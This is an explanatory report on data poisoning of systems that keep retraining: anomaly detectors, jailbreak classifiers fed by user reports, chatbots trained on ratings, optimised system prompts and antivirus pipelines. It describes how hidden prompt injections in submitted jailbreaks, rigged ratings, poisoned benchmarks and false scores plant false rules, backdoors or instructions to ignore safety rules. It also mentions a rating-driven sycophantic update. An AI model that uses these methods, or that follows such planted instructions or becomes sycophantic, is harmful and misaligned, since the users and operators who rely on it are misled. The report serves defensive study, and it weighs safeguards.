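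As a defence, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the detector's method with one from robust statistics, which limits how far unusual data can move an estimate. A median, for example, is more robust than a mean. If 1,000 genuine readings average zero and an attacker adds 50 readings of 100, the mean rises to about 4.8. The median moves only from around the 500th genuine reading, in ascending order, to around the 525th, however large the false readings are. The robust detector withstood the poisoning much better than the original.

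Some detectors are harder to move than this one. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and retrain as new readings arrive, and found them more robust to poisoning than detectors in other fields. This is possibly because the readings are physically linked, as when a pump raises the level in a tank, so an attacker has less freedom to invent plausible data. Gradual poisoning is therefore a risk to check for in each system, since the results on network traffic do not show how serious it is elsewhere.

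### A moving average under attack

A simple detector illustrates how the amount of data an attacker must add to poison a model gradually depends on how the model forgets old data. The detector represents each item as a point, takes the mean of its training data as the centre of normal activity, and accepts anything within a fixed radius of that centre. The attacker wants it to accept a point four radii from the present centre, so the centre must move three radii towards that point. The attacker can add training data but cannot change existing data.

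The best poison point lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. Once the detector has trained on it, the centre and the edge both move slightly, and the attacker places the next point on the new edge. Nelson and Joseph analysed this attack in 2006 for a detector that keeps all its data. If it starts with *n* points and the attacker adds *i*, the centre moves by at most

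*D* = ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

radii. Each new point has less influence because the total keeps growing. To move the centre by *D* radii, the attacker therefore needs about

*i* = *n*(e^*D* − 1)

points. With *n* = 1,000 and *D* = 3, that is about 19,000.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, asked what happens when the detector forgets. Suppose each new point displaces an average old one, so the mean always represents 1,000 points. Every poison point then moves the centre by one thousandth of a radius, however many came before:

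*D* = *i*/*n*.

Three radii now take only 3,000 points.

Forgetting is useful because it lets the detector follow honest changes. Suppose normal activity shifts by a small fraction of a radius, so the detector still accepts nearly all of it. The table compares the number of honest points needed to move the centre half that distance with the number of poison points needed to move it three radii.

| Detector | Honest points to adapt halfway | Poison points to move three radii |
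|---|---|---|
| Forgets, represents 1,000 points | about 700 | 3,000 |
| Forgets, represents 10,000 points | about 7,000 | 30,000 |
| Keeps everything, 1,000 points so far | 1,000 | about 19,000 |
| Keeps everything, 100,000 points so far | 100,000 | about 1.9 million |

A detector that forgets old data ten times faster adapts ten times faster, but takes a tenth as much effort to poison. At 1,000 points, a detector that keeps all its data adapts almost as quickly as one that forgets, and takes six times as much effort to poison. By 100,000 points, it can hardly adapt to legitimate changes at all.

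Changing which old point the detector discards does not remove the problem. Kloft and Laskov found that discarding the oldest point or a random one gives the attacker essentially the same linear progress. They also found that, in data with many features, a detector that replaces the old point closest to the new one could be even easier to poison than one that uses the average-replacement rule, although it seems safer because it preserves variety.

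The researchers then tried the attack on recorded web requests. They trained the detector on 250 ordinary requests and used real exploits from 20 classes as targets. The attacker had to overwrite no more than 35 percent of the initial number of training points, or about 88 requests, because real exploits lay much closer to the boundary than the three radii in the example. In these tests, the attacker fully controlled the incoming data and knew exactly how the detector worked.

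### Limiting the attacker's share

In practice, honest traffic keeps arriving during an attack and pulls the centre back. Let ν be the share of new points that the attacker supplies. On average, the attacker pushes the centre outwards by ν/*n* radii per point, and honest data pull it back by (1 − ν)*D*/*n*. The two balance when

*D* = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker with 5 percent of the traffic can move the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. With 50 percent, the limit is one radius, and with 75 percent it is three. Capping the attacker's share therefore protects the model much better than keeping a large store of old data, which only makes the attack take more effort.

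This calculation assumes that the detector trains on every honest point. If the centre moves far enough, some honest points fall outside the accepted region, the detector stops learning from them, and the pull back weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second safeguard. If more than a share α of honest points trigger alarms, the operator restores a safe version and temporarily stops updates. With this rule, the average shift is at most

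(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

For ν = 5 percent and α = 1 percent, this is about 0.063 radii. The safeguard makes the detector less adaptable, because a sudden change in honest data can also cause false alarms and stop the updates just when the detector needs them. The operator also needs a way to recognise honest points without relying on the detector.

### Poison timed to the order of updates

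When a model updates after every example, an attacker can gain by choosing when to submit poisoned examples as well as what to put in them. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied linear classifiers that adjust their weights slightly after each example. Their attacker could alter a limited number of examples anywhere in a stream of 400.

The best position for poisoned examples in the training sequence depends partly on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. If an estimate moves 1 percent of the way towards each new value, an old value retains only 37 percent of its original influence after another 100 values, and less than 2 percent after 400. Poison therefore affects the final estimate most when it arrives near the end. Some training methods instead make large updates at first and rapidly shrink them. Early poison can then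 move the model a long way, and later updates from clean examples are too small to bring it back.

In the experiments, attacks on the final classifier concentrated on the end of the stream when the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and on the beginning when it fell rapidly. Attackers who wanted every intermediate version to perform badly also tended to act early, and in some datasets they spread the poison along the stream. One effective method altered a block of examples at the start to teach the wrong rule, then altered others at regular intervals to reinforce it.

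Attacks designed around the order of the data did more damage than attacks that ignored the order or simply flipped labels, on all the datasets except a simple artificial one. Models with rapidly falling learning rates were the most vulnerable. But these attackers knew the entire stream in advance, including honest examples that would arrive later, and in some tests they altered 40 to 160 of the 400 examples. A real attacker would have to guess the future data and would usually control a much smaller share of the stream.

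Wang and Chaudhuri suggest deploying an average of recent versions instead of the latest one, so that no version depends heavily on a few examples. They did not test this. Averaging the most recent half of all versions would delay improvements, because the average would still include many versions from before a new attack appeared.

An operator could collect submissions into a batch and shuffle them before training. The attacker would then control which batch a submission enters but not its position within it. The buffer that *Curie* places before retraining could also serve this purpose, though waiting to collect a batch would slow the response to new attacks.

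### Screening what enters the training set

Each of these attacks depends on getting data into the training set. Operators can make that harder before they change the training method, but every restriction also excludes or delays some useful data.

Source verification means checking who supplied an example. A company might train only on submissions from paying customers with an established history, or from known security researchers. This makes it harder for an attacker to use many false identities, but it also reduces coverage of new attacks, since people who use them for real have little reason to register under their own names. Verification also doesn't check the content. A trusted researcher can pass on a jailbreak without noticing hidden instructions like those Huang and colleagues placed in theirs.

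Limiting how many examples each account can supply is a practical way to cap an attacker's share of the training data. If a training set has 10,000 examples and each account can supply five, controlling 1 percent takes 20 accounts. The operator should apply the limit after synthetic expansion. Because of expansion, Huang and colleagues needed only 18 submissions to reach about 1 percent, which four accounts could have supplied under a limit of five submissions each. Limits also restrict the best contributors. One skilled red-teamer may find more serious weaknesses than a thousand ordinary users, but exempting that person's account gives attackers a reason to steal it.

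Quarantine holds new data before training so that patterns across related submissions have time to show, such as fifty new accounts sending texts that mention the same product. The delay also leaves known attacks usable for longer. In the earlier example of jailbreak availability, with a gap of 20 days, a week's quarantine would raise the response time from 5 days to 12 and the share of time with a working jailbreak from 20 to 37.5 percent. An operator can shorten this exposure by blocking the known prompt immediately and delaying only its use in training. Quarantine is also a poor defence against poisoning that lasts longer than the waiting period.

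A trusted set contains data of verified origin that users and attackers cannot reach. An operator can use it to test each candidate example or include it in every round of training. In the moving-average detector, if half of every update comes from trusted data around the original centre, an attacker who supplies the other half can move the centre by at most one radius. But the trusted data also hold the centre back when normal activity changes, so staff have to keep renewing the set. If the set predates a new kind of jailbreak, the operator cannot use it to tell whether a submitted example of that jailbreak is genuine.

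Robust training limits how much any one example or small group of examples can change the model. It does not require knowing who sent the data. But the first examples of a real new attack, like poisoned examples, are rare and unlike the rest of the data, so limiting the influence of such examples may also delay the improvement that retraining was meant to provide.

These measures work better together because they restrict different things. Source verification and account limits reduce the attacker's share of the training data, quarantine gives staff time to find coordinated submissions, and trusted data can stop the model from drifting far in one direction. None of them reliably identifies a correctly labelled example that will cause harm on only one future input.

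### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

Testing a defence against known attacks does not show how much damage a better attacker could do. A certificate is a mathematical upper limit on the damage from any attack that meets certain conditions. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang's certificates applied to data that an attacker had poisoned before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) developed certificates for attackers who watch the model and change the poisoned data after every update.

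The certificate limits the average loss that an attacker can cause over an indefinitely long run. It assumes that each new example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε and that honest data come from a distribution that does not change. The attacker knows the model's entire history but can choose poison only from an allowed set, for example because the operator rejects extreme values.

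The calculation uses a function λ(θ) of the model's parameters θ. Let ℓ(θ) be the damage from the current model and θ′ the parameters after the next update. For any suitable λ, the long-run average damage is at most the largest possible value of

ℓ(θ) + average of λ(θ′) − λ(θ),

where the search covers all possible models and all allowed poison. This works because the changes in λ nearly cancel when one adds them up over many updates. The value of λ at the end of one step is its value at the start of the next, so only the first and last values remain, and dividing by a large number of steps makes their contribution vanish.

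A one-number example shows how this yields a limit. A model estimates an average by moving a fraction η of the way towards each new value *x*:

θ′ = θ + η(*x* − θ).

Honest values average zero, and the attacker wants to raise θ but cannot submit anything above *r*. The damage is ℓ(θ) = θ, and we choose λ(θ) = θ/η. If the attacker submits *z* whenever possible, λ changes on average by ε*z* − θ. Adding the damage θ leaves ε*z*, which is at most ε*r*. With 5 percent poison (ε = 0.05) and a maximum value of *r* = 10, the long-run average shift is therefore at most 0.5, however the attacker times the submissions.

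The limit *r* stays fixed here, whereas the detector in the earlier example accepts anything within one radius of its current centre, so an attacker who moves the centre also changes which poison the detector will accept. With 75 percent of the traffic, the attacker can shift that detector by three radii, but a fixed limit of one radius would hold the average shift to 0.75 radii. Operators can therefore better protect a model by checking new data against a fixed standard instead of the latest model, though this rejects more honest data as conditions change.

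Bose and colleagues use certificates to choose training settings as well as to evaluate them. They minimise the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certified loss under attack, which makes the trade-off between ordinary performance and protection explicit. The settings include the learning rate, the amount of added noise, and a penalty that keeps the parameters small. They choose these settings in advance on related datasets, because an operator does not know the future data.

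In one test, the model estimated averages in 20 dimensions. The researchers tuned its added noise on 10 randomly generated distributions and tested it on 50 others, where it performed much better under attack than an undefended model. Other tests used linear classifiers that separated pairs of image classes, such as the handwritten digits 1 and 7, with 1 to 5 percent of the data poisoned. The losses from three kinds of attack stayed below the certified limits. Some poorly chosen settings had much higher limits and were vulnerable in practice.

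The test closest to a chatbot setting used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. An existing language model turned each prompt and answer into a list of features, and a linear model learned to predict the rating from them. The certificate covered only the linear model. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work, so their method cannot yet certify a jailbreak classifier whose parameters are all retrained.

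Even for a linear model, an operator has to justify the value of ε. Per-account limits and identity checks can help justify it, but the guarantee does not cover an attacker with more accounts than the operator assumed. The assumption that honest data do not change is harder to satisfy, since operators retrain largely because the data change. A certificate calculated for one month's traffic may therefore need recalculating the next month, using data that the attacker has had another month to influence.

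## Experiments that poisoned language models through reports and ratings

Bose and colleagues' certificates do not cover whole language models, so the evidence on those models comes from researchers who built their own copies of an update cycle and attacked them. Some of these cycles learn from reported jailbreaks and others from users' ratings. In a few, a language model rewrites the instructions without changing the parameters.

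### Poisoned jailbreak reports

Rapid response expands a few observed jailbreaks into many training examples. Huang and colleagues rebuilt it with newer models than Peng and colleagues had used. The classifier was the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, and versions of Google's Gemini wrote the variations of the jailbreaks. Outsiders controlled only some of the submitted jailbreaks, and hid instructions in them to get harmless questions labelled as attacks.

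The researchers trained the classifier until it correctly labelled at least 90 percent of held-out examples for each jailbreak strategy. The poisoned versions could therefore have looked sound to an operator who tested them only on known jailbreaks.

The poisoned classifiers made most of their mistakes on whatever the attacker had targeted. In one test, the researchers laid out harmless exam questions as plain text, as multiple choice or in one of three computer formats, and poisoned 1 percent of the training set to make the classifier block one of the five formats. The classifier then blocked 91 percent of the questions in the targeted format when it was plain text, and 100 percent when it was any of the other four. Without poisoning, it blocked almost none. The rates were between 85 and 100 percent on harder science questions from another collection, so the classifier had learned to react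 to the format itself.

A narrow attack like this barely changes the overall false positive rate. After poisoning aimed at HTML, the classifier blocked at most 0.3 percent of the exam questions in any other format and at most 1.8 percent of the harder science questions. If 1 percent of a service's harmless prompts contained HTML, the overall false positive rate would rise by little more than one percentage point, but customers who paste in web pages would be unable to use the service.

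Attacks on subjects were less exact. When the attack targeted professional law, the classifier blocked 98 percent of questions on that subject. The figures for other targeted subjects were 96 percent for econometrics, 75 percent for international law, 73 percent for machine learning and 47 percent for school biology. On average, the classifier blocked 77.8 percent of questions on targeted subjects and 4.7 percent of questions on others. An attack on the name ChatGPT made the classifier block at least 95 percent of harmless questions that mentioned it, and up to 19 percent of those that mentioned its competitor Claude.

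The results for everyday questions are harder to interpret. In their summary, Huang and colleagues report false positive rates of up to 88 percent with 1 percent poisoning, but their chart covering four collections of such questions shows rates of 39 to 50 percent with 5 percent poisoning. They also found that poisoned reports could plant a backdoor that made the classifier miss many attacks it would otherwise have caught.

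The strongest false positive attacks depended on Gemini following the hidden instructions. When the researchers instead worked a product's name into ordinary jailbreaks, the classifier blocked only 6 to 9.5 percent of harmless questions about that product.

### What synthetic expansion multiplies

The experiment began with 900 jailbreaks, 300 for each of three strategies. The expansion model then wrote 1,000 variations for each strategy. Each jailbreak therefore produced about 3.33 training examples on average, so 18 submissions were enough to supply about 60 examples, or 1 percent of the training set.

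The pipeline used each jailbreak three or four times, so the 18 jailbreaks produced between 54 and 72 examples. Huang and colleagues treat 1 percent as an upper limit on the true rate, because the expansion model sometimes ignored the hidden instructions. If it had followed them half the time, the true rate would have been about 0.5 percent.

Expansion multiplies honest reports too, so it gave the attacker more examples but no larger share of the attack data. The attacker's 18 submissions were 2 percent of the 900 jailbreaks and produced about 2 percent of the 3,000 attacks in the training set. Adding 3,000 harmless prompts halved the attacker's share of the whole set to 1 percent. The attacker's share of the attack data depends on how many honest reports arrive at the same time.

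An operator may have very few examples of a new jailbreak. In one of Peng and colleagues' tests, the defence received a single jailbreak per strategy and expanded it into 1,000 examples. One poisoned report in its place could have supplied 1,000 of the 10,000 to 12,000 training examples, or 8 to 10 percent. Huang and colleagues write in a closing statement that a single input expands into hundreds of poisoned examples. This is wrong for their own experiments but plausible for an operator who has just seen the first case of a new jailbreak, which is when rapid response is most useful and easiest to poison.

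Poisoned data can still plant a backdoor after a language model has used it to write new training examples, even if the data contains no hidden instructions. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned benchmarks, the published tests that developers use to compare models. In some of their experiments, the developer had a language model write new training examples based on the poisoned test questions, and sometimes also removed any that closely resembled the originals. The backdoors still worked at least 90 percent of the time. The trained models also scored higher on the benchmark, which gives a developer a reason to keep using the data.

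These attackers supplied wrong answers along with the questions, poisoned 2 to 10 percent of the source data, and attacked models of only 3 to 4 billion parameters. In rapid response, the operator labels every expanded example as an attack, so an outsider can't supply wrong answers in this way. The result applies more directly to retraining cycles that expand complete examples from outside, where a generator that resists injections would not help.

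In other cases, an intermediate model removes the poison. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes attempts to plant security flaws in coding agents that improve their own tools after completing benchmark tasks. Most attempts failed. Sometimes the agent's model wrote the flawed code even without poisoning, and sometimes the model that proposed a new tool specified a safe version of it. Only two kinds of flaw passed every stage with both models tested.

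### Screening reports and replacing the generator

Huang and colleagues tried two defences. The first was a small language model that inspected each submission before expansion. It missed 10.3 percent of the poisoned submissions and flagged 3.8 percent of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker who needs 18 submissions to get through would have to send about 175, which account limits could make difficult. But the screening model did worse on some styles of attack, missing 24 percent of the hardest.

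The researchers also tried cleaning the flagged submissions so that the operator could still learn from the jailbreaks in them, but cleaning deleted the whole text in 35 percent of cases and left traces of the injection in 56 percent. Discarding flagged submissions is safer, though the operator then loses about one in 26 honest reports.

The second defence replaced Gemini with Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection. It ignored the hidden instructions, and the false positive rate on professional law fell from 98 percent to 0. The operator may lose little by using a weaker generator, since Peng and colleagues found that even a model with 8 billion parameters wrote useful variations.

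Huang and colleagues did not test either defence against an attacker who adapted to it. They used fixed, handwritten injections, and they warn that stronger attackers, such as those who have already beaten SecAlign, could get past the defences much more often. The 0 percent result therefore shows that the poisoning stops when the injection fails, but it gives little evidence of how often a determined attacker's injection would fail.

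### Do speed, generalisation and safety conflict?

Huang and colleagues also argue that rapid response cannot adapt quickly, generalise well and resist poisoning all at once, but they did not test this. A test would have to vary one of these properties, for example by holding reports for different lengths of time before training on them, and measure the effect on the other two.

Their result with SecAlign is some evidence against the claim, because changing the generator stopped the attack without an added waiting period. The evidence is incomplete because they report only the false positive rate for that classifier. The classifier might have generalised less well to new jailbreaks if SecAlign's variations were less diverse.

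Still, the three aims conflict. Quarantine leaves a working jailbreak in use for longer. A classifier that needs only 60 examples to learn a new technique can also learn a false rule from that many. Huang and colleagues suggest that harmless data might have to outnumber the poison by orders of magnitude to cancel it, which could slow adaptation. These are reasons to expect each gain in safety to have a drawback, but they don't rule out a design that achieves an acceptable level of all three.

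### Teaching false claims through ratings

A user who rates a chatbot's answer has less influence than one who submits a report, because the chatbot writes the text that enters training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes produce a false claim and sometimes an ordinary answer, then rates the false claim up and the ordinary answer down. Training on those ratings makes the model more likely to repeat the claim, and somewhat more likely to do so when other people ask about the same topic.

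The main experiments trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 10 percent of which the attacker supplied. The training method, KTO, makes answers with a thumbs-up more probable and answers with a thumbs-down less probable, while limiting how far the model moves from its earlier version. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a correct one in 5 percent of two-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51 or 65 percent, depending on the form of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge benchmark stayed at around 60 percent.

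Random guessing about the animal would select the false statement half the time, so the rise to 51 percent could mean only that the model no longer favored either statement. The text it writes without being given options is a better test of what it has learned. In the table, "direct" means that the researchers put false answers in the training data themselves, which an ordinary user could not do.

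| What the attacker taught | Access | Chosen in two-choice questions | Produced in free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Direct | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal | Prompts and ratings | 51–65% | Not at 10–40% poisoning; 16% when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned |
| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | 81% | Not at 10–40% poisoning |
| Insecure code | Prompts and ratings | 53% | 60% |

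With direct access, training on ratings made the model repeat a falsehood almost every time. When the attacker could only submit prompts and ratings, the model repeated the falsehood mainly in response to the attacker's unusual prompts, and little of this carried over to plain questions. A poster for *LLM Hypnosis* reports even lower rates in free-form answers after training on large amounts of data, at 11 percent for the invented animal and 8 percent for the false news.

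The insecure code did appear in free answers after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attack works better when it reinforces something the model already does than when it has to overcome existing knowledge. Programmers often skip this security check, so the code used to train a model probably contains many examples both with and without it, and ratings can easily change which version the model produces.

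According to the listing of *LLM Hypnosis* at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the effects persist with a second training method, DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. But the effect the paper reports with DPO is weak, at 11 percent in two-choice questions and 5 percent in free answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable with KTO, but KTO gave 51 to 65 percent in two-choice questions about the same invented animal.

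### Whether honest ratings dilute the poison

Hillel and colleagues found that poisoning still worked when ordinary examples far outnumbered the attacker's, as honest ratings would on a large service. Before any poisoning, the model chose the false financial news in 34 percent of two-choice questions. Adding 100 poisoned examples raised that rate by a statistically significant amount, and it was still 73 percent when those 100 were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples.

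One proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ratings of recipes or holiday plans push it in unrelated directions and don't offset the poisoning. If so, the number of poisoned ratings an attacker needs doesn't depend on the total number of ratings. In the moving-average detector, by contrast, honest data constantly pulled the centre back. Honest ratings would pull a language model back only if they concerned the same question as the poisoned ones, and few people ask about any particular falsehood.

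Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found in *PoisonBench* that the effect of poisoning rises with the attacker's share of the data, following a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The two findings are compatible because the share and the number of poisoned examples rise together in a dataset of fixed size, so varying one can't show which matters.

PoisonBench tested 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one set of attacks, the attacker altered 3 percent of the preference data so that a model would mention a chosen company, politician or political issue whenever a prompt contained a particular feature. The attacker could edit both prompts and answers, which is more access than someone who only submits ratings has. PoisonBench measured success as the percentage-point rise in how often the model mentioned the target, averaged over four targets.

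| Model | Parameters | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 | 9 billion | 0.7 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 66.9 |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 12.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 billion | 36.8 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 14 billion | 81.9 |

The larger Llama-2 was much harder to poison than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen-1.5 was much easier. An operator therefore can't infer a model's vulnerability from its size alone or from tests on another model, even one from the same family.

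### How close the experiments come to real services

None of these researchers attacked a live service. Huang and colleagues assumed that a judge model admits every working jailbreak and that nobody reads the submissions. Anthropic ranks reported jailbreaks by severity, and Sangfor's staff confirm each failure. A person reading a poisoned report might well notice the hidden instructions, since an automated screen caught nine in ten of them. Human review protects less when reports arrive faster than people can read them.

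The classifier in that experiment is a realistic size, because guardrails have to be small enough to respond quickly, and 18 reports is a realistic amount of effort. The ratings experiments are less realistic, because they used a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far smaller than a leading commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues also tried their prompts on GPT-5, which produced the false claim 43 percent of the time, so the first step of the attack works on a stronger model. However, they couldn't train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings.

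Ten percent is also a very high share of a large service's feedback. If a company trains on a million ratings, 10 percent is 100,000 ratings, and 100 ratings are 0.01 percent. The dilution test went no lower than about 1 percent, so it remains unknown whether 100 ratings would matter at that scale.

Companies train on ratings, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic, but outsiders rarely know how companies filter the ratings first. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial services may have safeguards the study could not evaluate. A limit of five ratings per account would force an attacker who needs 200 to control 40 accounts, which undermines the paper's claim that a single user is enough. An operator could also discard ratings of answers that only repeat a claim from the user's prompt. This would remove the simplest form of the attack on facts while losing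 little honest feedback.

Before publishing, Huang and colleagues warned the companies they thought their findings might affect. Hillel and colleagues contacted major providers, but neither paper describes any resulting changes.

### Poisoned instructions instead of parameters

An operator can also let a language model improve the instructions in a chatbot's system prompt. The optimising model reads a batch of requests, the chatbot's answers and a score for each answer, then rewrites the instructions to raise the scores. No parameters change, but the new instructions still depend on data from users.

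Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, ran this process for 50 rounds with GPT-4.1 as both chatbot and optimiser. They started from a one-sentence prompt asking the chatbot to be helpful and measured how often it complied with harmful requests that the optimiser had not seen. At the start, the chatbot complied with 7 or 8 percent of these requests. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the start to the worst round.

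| Requests and scores in the optimisation | Change in attack success |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, scored for helpfulness | −2 |
| Harmful requests, scored for correctness | +18 |
| Harmful requests containing false scores, scored for helpfulness | +23 |
| The same, with clear markers around each request | +7 |
| False scores, with 90 percent of requests from a mostly harmless collection | +10 |
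| Harmful requests containing false scores, scored for correctness | +48 |
| Harmful requests, with the attacker controlling the real scores | +48 |

Harmful requests alone had no bad effect when the score measured helpfulness. After the first batch, the optimiser added instructions to refuse them. The helpfulness score probably favoured refusals, because when the researchers scored correctness instead, attack success rose by 18 points without any false scores. An operator could introduce this weakness by accident when choosing a score.

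An attacker who controls the real scores, for example by breaking into an outside scoring service, can do severe damage. Manipulated scores raised the attack success rate even on the stronger GPT-5.1, from about 1 percent to 24 percent. An ordinary user can't change the real scores but can put false ones in the text of a request, which the optimiser may mistake for real feedback. When the real scores measured correctness, false ones raised attack success as much as control of the real scores did. When the real scores measured helpfulness, marking where each request begins and ends removed most of the effect without lowering the chatbot's helpfulness.

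Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once and recorded the worst round, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. The result with mostly harmless requests also lacks a proper comparison. They compared the 10-point rise with the run in which every request was harmful, but those requests had led the optimiser to add safety rules. A mixture with few harmful requests might have produced fewer such rules even without false scores.

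Poisoned instructions are easier to inspect than poisoned parameters. The most harmful prompt in these experiments told the chatbot to ignore its safety rules, which a reviewer would have spotted immediately before release. Subtler wording could escape notice, especially if the system releases new prompts automatically.

Several people or organisations may also optimise one prompt together, each submitting a version that a central server merges with the others. *CPInj* (2026) considers a participant who submits malicious instructions designed to survive both the merging and the other participants' later edits. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) studies a similar weakness in agents that turn records of past tasks into reusable written skills. An attacker who influences those records can influence a skill that the agent later trusts as guidance,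 without changing the model's parameters or its stored memories.

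## Recorded cases of poisoned learning in operating services

In the experiments on SpamBayes and on language models, researchers planted the poison themselves and could follow its effects. Outsiders cannot do this with a live service, so they depend on what its operator or other witnesses publish. A complete account would come from someone in a position to know and would show who could supply data, what they supplied, whether the operator updated the model on it and what harm followed. Most public accounts lack at least one of these elements. The cases below concern a spam filter, antivirus products and a chatbot, and all predate ChatGPT.

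### Gmail's "not spam" reports

Some of the most advanced spam groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", according to Elie Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). Anyone with a Gmail account can file such reports. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

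Bursztein's post is good first-hand evidence that attackers try this, but he does not say whether any of the attempts succeeded. He also does not say how many false reports there were, how much spam got through, or whether Google released a version trained on the reports.

Gmail's design may have limited the damage. It combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other methods, so a spammer who skewed one might still not get past the others. Bursztein also advises operators to limit how many examples each user can contribute to training, though he does not say which limits Gmail had at the time.

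His post includes a 2017 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app in the app stores. Bad ratings can lower an app's ranking without any model learning from them, so the campaign manipulated feedback but is not a recorded case of poisoned training.

### Harmless files that antivirus products learned to block

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility program as malicious. Jia and Batchelder (2013), who worked at Microsoft, traced the errors to files that someone had planted the day before. Their paper, *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, reports that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

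Antivirus companies receive far more files than their staff can examine, so they automate much of the work. Microsoft's system collected files, classified them, generated signatures (patterns that identify a malicious file) and sent the signatures to customers. Many of the files came through VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file. VirusTotal checks each upload with many antivirus products and shares it with the products' makers.

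Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, describe how the attacker used this route:

1. The attacker took harmless files and inserted fragments of the signatures that Microsoft and other companies used.
2. The attacker uploaded about 300 of these files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.
3. Microsoft's system mistook the files for disguised malware and generated signatures for them.
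4. At least one signature matched the harmless code, which the altered file had in common with the genuine one, so customers' computers blocked the genuine file.

Other companies passed on the altered files and wrote signatures for them too. One partner copied a faulty signature from Microsoft and produced a false alarm itself.

A second series of about 2,000 junk files began in late April. Each was built so that its short checksum (a number computed from a file's contents) would match another file's. One of them nearly caused another false alarm. Microsoft then required a match on a longer checksum and taught its system to recognise harmless files with planted fragments.

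Two of the planted files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a company that compares antivirus products. If a test counts a harmless file as malware, a product that correctly ignores the file loses points, so its maker has a reason to flag the file too.

The incident shows that outsiders can corrupt an automatic update cycle and harm customers within a day. It is weaker evidence about models whose parameters change with each update, because Batchelder and Jia do not name a machine-learning model that Microsoft retrained on the files. A new signature, like a blocklist entry, affects only the files that match it.

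Moscow-based Kaspersky Lab had a similar problem in November 2012, when its products blocked genuine files from the gaming platform Steam, the Chinese messaging service QQ and the Russian internet company Mail.ru. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, chief executive Eugene Kaspersky (2015) explains that over several months the company had received several dozen altered copies of these files through VirusTotal and similar channels. The copies contained malicious code placed exactly where automatic systems would look for it.

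Kaspersky Lab's system stored the copies as malware. The false alarms started only months after the first poisoned files, when the makers of the genuine programs released new versions that closely resembled the stored copies. Eugene Kaspersky does not say how many customers the errors affected.

In Reuters' *Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals*, two other companies described planted files. AVG's former chief technology officer recalled about four waves a year for four years, ending in early 2013, after AVG introduced filters against them. Avast found many altered network drivers, in versions for different languages. Neither company gave figures for the damage.

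### The allegation against Kaspersky Lab

In the Reuters report, published on 14 August 2015, two unnamed former employees of Kaspersky Lab said that the company itself had tricked rivals into blocking harmless files for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said that Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his products. According to them, researchers spent weeks or months at a time working out how to fool rivals' software.

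The former employees declined to describe any attack in detail. Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident, and Batchelder had told his staff at Microsoft not to look for the culprit.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and pointed out that it had been a victim in 2012. When Reuters later asked about emails from anonymous sources, Kaspersky Lab (2015) said the emails might not be genuine and repeated its denial. The 2012 incident does not settle the matter, because a company can be both a victim and an attacker. The word of two unnamed people does not settle it either.

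Both sides agree that Kaspersky Lab ran an experiment with harmless files and announced it in 2010. It uploaded the files (10 according to Reuters, 20 according to Kaspersky Lab) to VirusTotal with its own verdict that they were malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had also declared them dangerous. Kaspersky Lab says it wanted to show that rivals were copying verdicts without examining the files, and that it gave the samples to journalists.

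The experiment shows that Kaspersky Lab knew how to plant a false verdict and resented the copying. The resentment fits the motive the former employees described, but a published test with useless files is very different from a secret attack on programs people need.

Boris Sharov, who ran the rival Russian company Dr.Web, described a comparable test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent slightly altered clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them at once, and half of all products did a week later, although Dr.Web had never labelled them malicious. Sharov was not convinced that Kaspersky Lab had attacked anyone deliberately.

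Copying of this kind removes the protection that several labellers should provide. In the earlier spam-filter example, taking the majority verdict of three labellers cut the error rate from 10 to 2.8 percent. If two of them copy the third, the rate returns to 10 percent, and their unanimous verdict looks more reliable than it is. Similarly, when an operator trains on files that 14 companies have labelled malicious, the labels may all come from one company's judgment.

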